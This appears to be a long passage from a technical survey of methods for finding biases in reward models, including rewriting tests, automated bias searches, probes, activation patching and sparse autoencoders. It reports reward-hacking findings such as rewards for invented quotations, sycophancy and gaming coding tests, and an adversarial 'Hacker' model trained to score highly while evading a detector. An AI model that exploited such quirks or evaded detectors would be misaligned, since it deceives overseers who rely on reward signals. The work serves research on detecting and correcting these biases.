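Invariance is difficult to test with rewrites because the unwanted changes they introduce cancel only on average. Even a reward model that was perfectly invariant to length would score the two rewrites of an answer slightly differently. The longer rewrite scored lower in three of the eight ELI5 examples. This could mean that ArmoRM penalises length in those answers, or just that GPT-4o's wording varied.

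A practical compromise is to estimate the average effect separately for different kinds of prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tried this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, testing seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, a successor to the Skywork model discussed earlier. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, only bold type raised the model's scores. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised them substantially. A developer who tested only the broad mixture would have missed this effect.

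*Beyond Reward Hacking* avoids rewrites because it's hard to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterfactual of length 50. It instead trains the reward model towards scores that are statistically independent of the feature. Under the paper's causal assumptions, this independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. When those assumptions fail, independence can be the wrong target. For example, the reward model that gave 3 points for completeness was perfectly invariant to length, yet its scores were not independent of length because long responses were more often complete.

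Designers do not always want invariance. Most would be happy for a reward model to favour lists in a recipe but not in a condolence letter. Invariance suits features that should never matter, such as the number of spaces between words.

### Explaining one comparison at a time

*RATE* can only test a feature that someone has thought of. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, cover more features by testing 15 attributes on each comparison, including harmlessness, assertiveness, clarity and verbosity. They start with two responses that the reward model has scored. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then edits around them to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual explanation, and one that leaves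 the preference unchanged is called a semifactual.

In tests on three small reward models, this method found edits that reversed the preference from both sides in 69% of comparisons on a harmlessness dataset and 80% on a helpfulness dataset. Asking GPT-4o for random changes did so in 22% and 21%. On a third dataset, with much longer responses, the rates were 33% for the method and 4% for random changes.

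The explanations can distinguish reward models that make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, a user wanted private information about a phone number, and two of the three models preferred the response that withheld it. One changed its preference when GPT-4o made that response less polite, less relevant or less assertive. The other changed its preference only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness, which suggests that its preference depended more on privacy. Jiang and colleagues also counted how often editing each attribute reversed a preference across many comparisons. On the harmlessness dataset, the second model stood out for its sensitivity to harmful content, and it was the only one trained on that dataset.

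These reversal rates don't measure effect size. An edit that changes a score by half a point reverses a preference if the two responses are 0.3 points apart but not if they are a whole point apart, so a high rate may only mean that the original scores were close. The edits also change more than the named attribute. GPT-4o had instructions to make the edited response better or worse than its rival, so a good reward model should react to many of the edits.

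The method is more useful for finding possible quirks, which a cleaner test can then check. When GPT-4o made responses less appropriate, it often changed questions such as "What do you mean?" to "What the hell do you mean?", and some scores went up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such cases. The smallest models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of them, the OffsetBias model in 30%, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in 15%. Inserting only two words leaves little room for unwanted changes.

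### Searching for quirks that nobody has named

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, had a quirk involving triple spaces between words. They found it by having language models propose the features as well as test them, since a fixed list of attributes would never have included triple spaces.

A bias here is a feature that raises the reward model's average score but that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers less than half the time. The search starts with a topic, such as requests for the assistant's political opinions. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, the reward model scores the answers, and another language model looks for features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Rewriters add each proposed feature to a sample of responses, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions with and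 without it. The search keeps the features that best combine a high reward with a low preference rate from the judge. A language model then writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

The triple spaces came out of this process by a roundabout route:

| Round | Feature | Effect on reward | Share of comparisons in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
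| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A chance typo in one of the sampled answers prompted this line of search. The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, so testing only the initial idea would have found nothing. The model also gave higher scores to answers with the extra spaces on most, but not all, other conversational topics that called for plain text.

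The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, which were then tested on new prompts with rewriters from three companies. Ten met a strict threshold for both the reward model and the judge in results from at least two of the three rewriters. One candidate was a made-up quotation. When a user asked whether a video game update had secretly added a feature, the assistant originally answered that it couldn't verify this, and the rewrite added a made-up statement from the developer. This led Wang and colleagues to test invented details more generally, using questions about events that never happened. These details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that a rater picks the response with invented details.

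The search uses only one rewrite per response. Few of the original responses had the features being tested, so Wang and colleagues saved money by using the originals as the versions without them. Any other changes the rewriters made therefore stay in the estimate. Using several rewriters helps only if they tend to make different extra changes. The judge provides some extra protection. If a rewriter also tidied up the text, the judge's assessment would probably improve along with the score, making the feature less likely to qualify.

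It is harder to know what the search missed. Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step would propose them. The first step was most reliable when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the relevant feature. If none of the samples has a feature, the search can only find it later, as a variation on another feature. They also compared searches of different depths, each with a total of 320 candidates. Five rounds beat a single large batch, but they ran each version only once.

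Some of the quirks may never matter in training. A policy that almost never writes triple spaces gives the reward model little chance to reward them. With β at 0.1, an extra 0.41 points multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing the triple-spaced version of an answer rather than the normal one by about 60, but those odds can still be negligible if they started out low enough. Invented details are more worrying, because language models already produce them.

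For very short answers, a researcher can skip proposals and score every possible answer, as Christian and colleagues did in their one-word comparisons of Gemma-based and Llama-based models. They call the method exhaustive token search, and it goes back to their 2025 study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The search needs no rewriter, so there are no unwanted changes to correct for. It also needs no list of suspected features, so it won't miss a favourite just because the researcher didn't think to look for it. But most quirks in this field, including padding, list formatting and unearned confidence, need more than one token to appear. Scoring every longer answer quickly becomes impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives 10 billion possible two-token answers.

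### Training a model to explain the scores

The methods so far must be repeated for every new reward model or comparison. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of rewriting tests to train a language model to explain new comparisons directly. This model reads a prompt and two scored responses and writes short descriptions, called mechanisms, of what the reward model may have rewarded, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

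A mechanism has to pass two tests. When a rewriter adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, its score should rise, and when the rewriter removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, its score should fall. The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then generates several mechanisms for each of 4,000 comparisons, and direct preference optimization trains it to favour those that pass both tests over those that don't.

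One published example shows a quirk in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The prompt asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One response just answers 4, and the other works through several steps to reach 24. Both are wrong, but the model scored the worked answer 4.8 and the bare one 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the worked answer lowered its score by 3.6.

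He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new comparisons for each of three reward models, with three mechanisms per comparison. Between 38% and 48% of the mechanisms passed both tests after the preference training, up from 25% to 40% before it, depending on the reward model and on which language model served as the explainer. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without any special training and 19% to 23% for the contrastive explanations of Jiang and colleagues.

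More than half of the trained explainer's mechanisms therefore failed at least one test, and the tests are lenient because they count only the direction of the score change. A rise of 0.01 counts the same as a rise of 5. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests, but the real baseline is uncertain. GPT-4o's mechanisms passed the adding test less than half the time, possibly because the rewriter couldn't apply some of them.

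Requiring success in both directions helps with the rewriter's unwanted changes. If a rewriter always makes text more polished, and polish raises the score, the adding test becomes easier but the removing test becomes harder. The two tests don't correct for how the responses were chosen, however. One was chosen for its high score and the other for its low score, so almost any careless edit might lower the high score and raise the low one. Making unrelated edits to the same responses would show how many mechanisms pass for that reason alone.

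He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for biases and train against them. They found six in RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive phrasing, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. For each bias, GPT-4o wrote the behaviour into rejected responses, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. A separate call to GPT-4o checked that the behaviour was present and that the preferred response was still better. He and colleagues mixed the pairs that passed, between 528 and 811 for each reward model, with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward models on them. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the same total amount of data, using only ordinary pairs. The table gives the results as percentages. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test for reliance on superficial features, and JudgeBench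 tests general ability to judge responses.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
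| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

The targeted pairs helped the two older models most, and general ability changed little. But the ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench, so targeting the discovered biases added only 0.4 to 3 points there. It added more on JudgeBiasBench, with gains of 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. For the Skywork model, the difference between ordinary and targeted pairs is too small to mean much.

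### Who decides that a mechanism is a quirk

Rewriting can show that a feature changes the score, but someone still has to decide whether it should. He and colleagues first use human preferences to judge this. They count a mechanism as a possible bias only if it passes both tests and comes from a comparison where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the candidates.

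Like the disagreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, this rule can't reveal a quirk that the reward model shares with its raters. It is less likely to catch a quirk the more closely the reward model has copied it.

Wang and colleagues use an AI judge in place of the raters, which can expose quirks that the reward model and its raters share. However, this misses any quirks that the judge shares with the reward model, which could well include a bias toward detailed answers or neat formatting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search works for any two models and finds what one favours and the other doesn't, even if neither is better. They also removed by hand any candidates that people wouldn't find undesirable.

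Some of the remaining candidates are debatable. One is suggesting, in replies to people who believe in conspiracy theories, that they see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. In one example, the original response to a question about chemtrails is a bare refusal, and the rewrite adds this suggestion. Some designers would find it condescending and others would insist on it. The six biases of RM-Mistral-7B raise a similar problem. Precise statements of uncertainty count as one of these biases because they can make an answer look more credible than it is, but He and colleagues also found that the same reward model favours answers that admit uncertainty or missing information, which most designers want. Whether a stated 80% confidence is justified depends on the evidence behind it, which a rewriting test doesn't examine.

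*Beyond Reward Hacking* acknowledges in a footnote that the "true" causal relationship its method aims for is whatever the user believes to be true. The designers have to decide which features should leave the score unchanged, and for which kinds of prompt, and it's easier to do this honestly before they see the results. If they write their decision down in advance, a rewriting test can show that they were wrong about the reward model, and they won't also have to work out what they wanted from it.

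## Finding a quirk inside the model: probes, attribution and patching

Rewriting tests can't show which internal activations carry a quirk, or which of those affect the score. Probes are the easiest way to look for these activations, but they give the weakest evidence. Attribution splits the score into contributions from each part of the network. Activation patching changes the activations, so it can test for cause and effect, but it takes longer and its results are easy to misread.

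### Fitting a probe

To build a probe for confident wording, a researcher collects responses labelled as confident or hedged, runs each one through the reward model, and saves the hidden state h at the last token. The usual probe is a logistic regression,

P(confident) = σ(u·h + c),

where training sets the vector u and the constant c and leaves the reward model alone. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new responses. Scaling u to length 1 gives a direction for confidence. Subtracting the average hidden state of the hedged responses from that of the confident ones also gives a direction, which some of the correction methods in later sections use.

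A flexible enough probe can score well by memorising. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the probe on a control task. In their part-of-speech experiments, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task looks nothing like natural language, and that the ideal model for it is a pure memoriser.

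Whole responses rarely repeat the way words do, so researchers who probe reward models usually shuffle the labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should be about 50% accurate on new responses. If it does better, the experiment has a flaw, such as overlap between the training and test sets. But this control won't catch a probe that has learned the wrong property. If the confident responses in the sample are also shorter, a probe that detects only length will pass.

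Controlling for surface features can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) probed 50 generative judges, which are language models that read two answers and name the better one. They used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. A probe trained on human preferences reached 84.6% accuracy, but always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After they regressed out nine surface features, including length and position, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Nearly half of its margin over chance had come from those features.

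The judges' own verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even though their hidden states contained information about which answer was better. Mukherjee and Sitaram found something similar in scalar reward models, where a middle-layer reading had a correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the score's. A probe for quality can therefore succeed on a reward model even when much of the information it finds doesn't affect the model's score.

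### What probe accuracy predicts

Wang, Huo and colleagues turned probing into a benchmark called MRMBench in *Probing Preference Representations* (2026). Its six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled training responses and about 1,000 test responses. The easy version of each task has two labels, such as succinct and verbose, and the hard version has three. The probe is a single linear layer on the final hidden state, trained for one pass through the data.

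On the easy version, the published reward models averaged between 71% and 80%, and none ranked high on every task. A baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2%, while a reward model trained from the same language model on a large preference collection averaged 79.6%.

Some of these figures may not reflect anything in the hidden states. Five reward models with different origins all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Most likely, their probes gave almost every response the most common label. One small model, RM-Gemma-2B, scored 54.5% on harmlessness with two labels and 45.5% with three. These add up to 100%, as they would if its probe had called everything harmful in one version and everything harmless in the other. Reporting the score for always guessing the most common label would show whether the probes did any better than that.

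To test whether MRMBench predicts a reward model's usefulness, Wang and colleagues trained ten of them, using two Llama models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. They then trained a policy against each reward model with PPO and compared its answers with those of the starting model. For all six tasks, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the reward models differed only in size and amount of data, and a larger model or more data would probably improve both probe accuracy and win rate. It's less clear that probe accuracy could help developers choose between reward models with different training recipes.

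Probe accuracy also doesn't indicate whether a reward model rewards or penalizes a quirk. A probe could perfectly separate wordy answers from succinct ones using the hidden states of a model that adds points for wordiness or one that deducts them.

Wang and colleagues also tried to work out which dimensions a reward model relies on for a particular response. They clustered the hidden states of labelled responses for each task and took a short distance between the new response and a cluster centre as a sign of reliance. Distance doesn't establish reliance, because moving a hidden state at right angles to the reward head's weights w changes its distance from the centres but not its score. Skipping responses that were far from every centre still improved PPO. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against about 57% for ordinary PPO and 54% when PPO skipped the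 same number at random. A long distance probably means that the response is unlike the labelled ones, so its score is less trustworthy.

### Splitting the score along the reward head

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, builds its hidden state by addition. It starts with an embedding of the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Since the reward head only takes a weighted sum of the result, the score splits into the same pieces:

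r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b,

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ. Each term is the number of points that one component adds directly to the score. Subtracting the rejected response's terms from the preferred response's shows how much each component contributes to the gap between them. This is attribution, and it requires no approximation and no extra training.

Llama-based models complicate the split because they divide the hidden state by its overall size before it reaches the head. The split is still exact for a given response if we divide every term by the same number. But that number depends on all the components, so removing one would change how much the others contribute to the score. Nadaf leaves this rescaling out of the projections and accepts a small inconsistency between the intermediate layers and the final score.

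Applying the same projection, w·h + b, to the hidden state after each layer shows how the gap between two responses grows along the reward head's axis. Nadaf did this for Skywork and ArmoRM on about 695 preference pairs each from RewardBench (200 each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and 95 for verbosity). In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network in every category. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the timing varied much more from pair to pair. That may be because ArmoRM combines 19 objectives, which Nadaf averaged to get a single w.

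These figures show the depth at which a preference becomes visible along w, but the network may in effect have determined it well before then. In 34 of 39 generative judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram could change the verdict by replacing activations at an earlier layer than the first one where they could read it. The median depths were 58% for changing the verdict and 91% for reading it.

Attribution also pointed to the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the ten most frequent components were nearly the same for every category, with overlaps of 82% to 100%. Attribution by layer is therefore a poor way to locate a quirk, because the same late components contribute most whether the responses differ in safety or in verbosity. Splitting the hidden state into finer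 features, as sparse autoencoders do, might separate safety from verbosity.

### Concept directions and dose-response tests

Nadaf compared w with directions for agreement, helpfulness and formality, as well as the verbosity, confidence and hedging directions mentioned earlier. In Skywork, the six cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.03, so these values aren't due to chance. But beating chance is a weak test, since even opposites like confidence and hedging both pass it. A stricter baseline would be a direction extracted the same way from two sets of texts that differ in something irrelevant, such as topic.

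In a dose-response test, the researcher adds a multiple αv of a concept direction v to the hidden state and records the score for several values of α. Nadaf used six values between −2 and 2. For Skywork, the results fell on straight lines, with slopes from 0.71 for hedging to 1.00 for agreement. Nadaf presents the slopes as causal and the straight lines as strong evidence that the model represents these concepts linearly.

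Dividing each of the six slopes by its cosine gives almost the same number, between 2.8 and 2.95. This is expected, because the reward head adds w·v to the score for each unit of movement along v at the last layer, and w·v is the cosine multiplied by the length of w. The slopes therefore provide almost no information beyond the cosines. At the last layer, moving along any direction that has a positive cosine with w raises the score linearly, even if the direction came from noise and represents no concept.

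The test is more informative when the researcher adds the direction at an earlier layer and lets the later layers process the change. It then needs a comparison with random directions of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the output. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) made this comparison in language models. Directions for sycophancy and similar biases recovered 7% to 20% of the answers that a biasing cue had flipped, while random directions of matched strength recovered under 5%.

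Even a direction that beats random ones may not represent the concept it is named after. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for a concept can reverse their predictions when the concept conflicts with the probability the model gives an answer. A direction built to favour correct answers sometimes made incorrect ones relatively more likely. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to improve correctness, including using the weights of a probe that could predict correctness. All seven changed the model's outputs, but none consistently improved them. So when a confidence direction raises a reward model's score, the researcher still needs to check that rewriting responses to sound more confident has the same effect.

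### Patching a preference pair

Activation patching needs two inputs, which can be the preferred and rejected responses in a preference pair. The researcher first runs the reward model on both responses and saves the activations. In noising, they rerun the model on the preferred response but replace one component's output with the output saved from the rejected response. The change in score shows how much the preferred response's score depended on that component. In denoising, they rerun the model on the rejected response with one component's output taken from the preferred response, and measure how much of the score gap this closes.

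Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose two attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention block, each become active when a response contains a list, and the score rises by 2 points if at least one of them is active. Noising either head alone has no effect because the other is still active, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither head matters. Denoising either head alone adds the full 2 points.

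Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two results, here 0 − 2 = −2, an interaction effect. They prove that its size is limited by how much the component's output differs between the two inputs, how much the signals that bypass the component differ, and how sharply the later computation curves. In tests on language models, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically when the inputs differed by a single word, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar inputs, the correlation fell as low as 0.10.

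Preference pairs are convenient inputs for patching but not good ones, because the two responses usually differ in almost every word. A counterfactual rewrite that changes only "certainly" to "possibly" would give cleaner results. Padding is harder to study this way because adding words shifts the position of everything after them.

Nadaf used noising on ordinary preference pairs to check whether attribution identifies the components that matter. For each pair, Nadaf patched all 64 attention and MLP blocks one at a time, then compared the blocks' ranking by patching effect with their ranking by attribution. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

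| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, and patching the second changed it by 11.5. In the correctness pair, patching attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects, between 13 and 16 points.

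Each correlation comes from one preference pair. Attribution and the layer-by-layer projections used 695 pairs per model, but patching took about half an hour per pair and covered only three pairs per model. The averages of −0.256 and −0.027 are therefore suggestive at best.

The size of the effects is another reason for caution. Skywork's scores differed by an average of 6.4 points within each helpfulness pair. Replacing every activation would change the score by exactly the gap between the two responses, so a 30-point change from one component suggests that patching put the network into a state that neither response would produce. Nadaf's library copies activations position by position, so the fortieth token of one response gets the output computed for an unrelated fortieth token in the other. Doing this in the first layer mostly scrambles the text. The library can also check for patched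 activations far outside the normal range, which could show how often patching produces such abnormal states.

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a much larger comparison and found a weak positive relationship. Attribution correlated with the effect of knocking a component out at 0.31 across 41 generative judges and 0.32 for scalar reward models. They found that the correlation was low because about 82% of the effect they studied reached the output indirectly, through other components, and attribution counts only what a component sends straight to the output. So Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploring and patching for causal claims holds up better than the negative correlations.

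Interventions can also locate particular quirks. In the generative judges, switching off a few top-ranked attention heads reduced the bias towards an answer's position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Heads chosen on one benchmark also cut the bias by 51% on others. For length, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a direction from the hidden states, and their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11 while agreement with human labels stayed the same. This result is stronger evidence than any probe accuracy because changing the activations changed the bias. Position bias can't arise in the same way in a scalar reward model, which scores one response at a time.

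### Tests that are too small to rank reward models

Nadaf's library also compares scores for biased and neutral versions of a response. Each of these tests used only one to three pairs. The results are effect sizes, meaning the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Positive values mean the biased version scored higher on average.

| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
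|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

With only two pairs, the effect size can be enormous by chance. If the score falls by 1.0 in one pair and 1.1 in the other, the effect size is about −15. If it falls by 0.5 and 1.6, the average fall is the same, but the effect size is about −1.3. A fifth test, for repetition, had only one pair and returned an infinite effect size. Skywork and ArmoRM may differ on confidence and formatting, but the results in the table are not enough to establish that. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias for reliable claims.

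### Detecting exploitation from hidden states

Probes usually look for a property that someone has named. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead trained a classifier to recognise responses that earn a high score without deserving it. The classifier, called the Auditor, reads a frozen reward model's final hidden state and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. They also trained a language model, the Hacker, to write high-scoring responses while avoiding detection.

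The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred responses from the original dataset that also passed a check against task-specific measures of quality. Its exploitative examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good. To filter them, Beigi and colleagues give each one a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. C is the cosine between the movement in hidden-state space from the rejected response to the preferred one and the movement from the rejected response to the Hacker's. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, which is high because the Hacker's response gained a lot of reward by moving in an unusual direction. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2.

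The researchers tested three kinds of exploitation: sycophancy, excessive length, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. They compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, so the reward alone did not help tell them apart. The Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4's estimates, based on the text alone, were 0.78 and 0.34.

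The Auditor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploitative one, was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for coding. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates below 9% for high-reward responses. Those rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same data, so the AUC figures presumably come from a harder test.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected length exploits, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from coding was much weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy and length exploits look similar in the reward model's hidden states, and that a single detector could catch both.

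The two properties are also related in ordinary text, but sycophantic replies are sometimes the shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Replies that endorsed the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If sycophantic answers are often short, a detector that only measured length would have trouble with both problems, so the overlap that Beigi and colleagues found may involve something other than length.

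The Auditor could be recognising the Hacker's style rather than exploitation, because the genuine examples all come from a dataset and the exploitative ones all come from the Hacker. When Beigi and colleagues skipped the filter and treated every Hacker response as exploitative, the average AUC was still 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the full method. The Hacker's style might carry over from sycophancy to length, where the responses are ordinary prose, but not to code. Testing the Auditor on good responses written by the Hacker would help show whether it detects exploitation or only the Hacker's style.

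They did rule out a different shortcut, that the Auditor had simply learned to measure C, which helps select the training examples. They built a test set where genuine responses had low values of C and exploits had high ones. On this set, a detector based directly on C fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than chance, while the Auditor fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

The policies' behaviour follows a different pattern from the detectors' transfer results. Training a Hacker on coding exploits raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, while training on length raised it only to 41.8%. Two kinds of exploitation can therefore look different in the hidden states even when training a policy on one increases the other, so a developer can't use the detectors' transfer results to predict which quirks will appear together.

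The Auditor is also a large probe, with 25 to 50 million parameters. Its average estimates show that a signal is present, but not where in the network it arises or whether the reward head uses it. The Auditor can still be useful in training without that information. When Beigi and colleagues multiplied the reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate while training a Llama 3.1 8B policy, the sycophancy rate was 36.4%, compared with 67.6% under ordinary PPO and 34.1% before reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples instead gave a rate of 43.1%.

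The method is weakest on quirks that come from the raters. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, the change from a rejected response to a preferred one already includes an increase in confidence. A Hacker response that exaggerates this trait will have a high C and a low suspicion score, so the filter will tend to leave it out of the exploitative examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this and other failures that come from flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy.

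## Sparse autoencoders and the features that move the reward

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in preference data. Researchers can also train them on a reward model's own activations to split its score more finely than attribution by layer does. If one of the resulting features responds to bulleted lists, a researcher can work out how many points the lists added.

### How the score splits into features

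Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of text but no labels. The researcher runs the text through the reward model, saves the hidden state h at one layer, and trains an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder turns h into a list z of activations, one per feature, with several times as many features as h has entries. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder reconstructs h from those K. The offset b_pre is learned. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Some designs replace TopK with a penalty on the total size of the activations.

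Each feature i has a direction fᵢ, its column of W_dec. The rebuilt state ĥ is the offset plus the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Limiting the number of active features may make them interpretable, because an autoencoder that can use only 64 features to describe a hidden state does best if each one captures something that often occurs as a unit.

If h is the hidden state that the reward head reads, the score splits into

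r = Σ zᵢ (w·fᵢ) + w·(h − ĥ) + constant.

The quantity w·fᵢ is the feature's alignment with the reward head, in points per unit of activation. Suppose an autoencoder has found three features. Response A is correct and written in prose. Response B is mostly wrong, but it is written as a list and apologises for any confusion.

| Feature | Alignment | Activation in A | Points in A | Activation in B | Points in B |
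|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bulleted list | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| Apology | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | 3.00 | | 3.45 |

B wins by 0.45 points, which corresponds to a 61% chance that a rater prefers it. With the list feature set to zero, A would win by 2.75 points, which corresponds to a 94% chance. Comparing the alignments alone would not have revealed the problem, because correct reasoning has a higher alignment than the list feature. The list feature matters more in B because it is so active there.

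The example leaves out the error term, w·(h − ĥ). Training penalizes errors equally in every direction of the hidden state, but only errors along w change the score. In the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, moving the hidden state one unit along w changes the score by almost 3 points, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the hidden state well and still lose much of what determines the score.

Most researchers also train sparse autoencoders on a middle layer, where the exact split doesn't apply and they have to intervene on a feature to measure its effect.

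### The first attempts

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to small language models that they had fine-tuned on feedback. These models were policies, not reward models. One task rewarded cheerful text, using a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. The reward was the sum of the ratings in a text, divided by five and limited to between −10 and +10. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could compare it with what a probe inferred from the autoencoder's output. They also had GPT-4 describe the features, and those it judged relevant were similar to the probe's.

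In 2024, two researchers studied an actual reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they used a linear approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to affect the score most, then removed those one at a time and reran the model.

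Many of the influential features were superficial. The reward model penalised "I don't know", repetition of an earlier answer, and web addresses. It rewarded exchanges of thanks and responses in which the assistant told users that they were right and it stood corrected. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. In test prompts the researchers wrote themselves, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing four related features eliminated much of that increase, and in some versions all of it.

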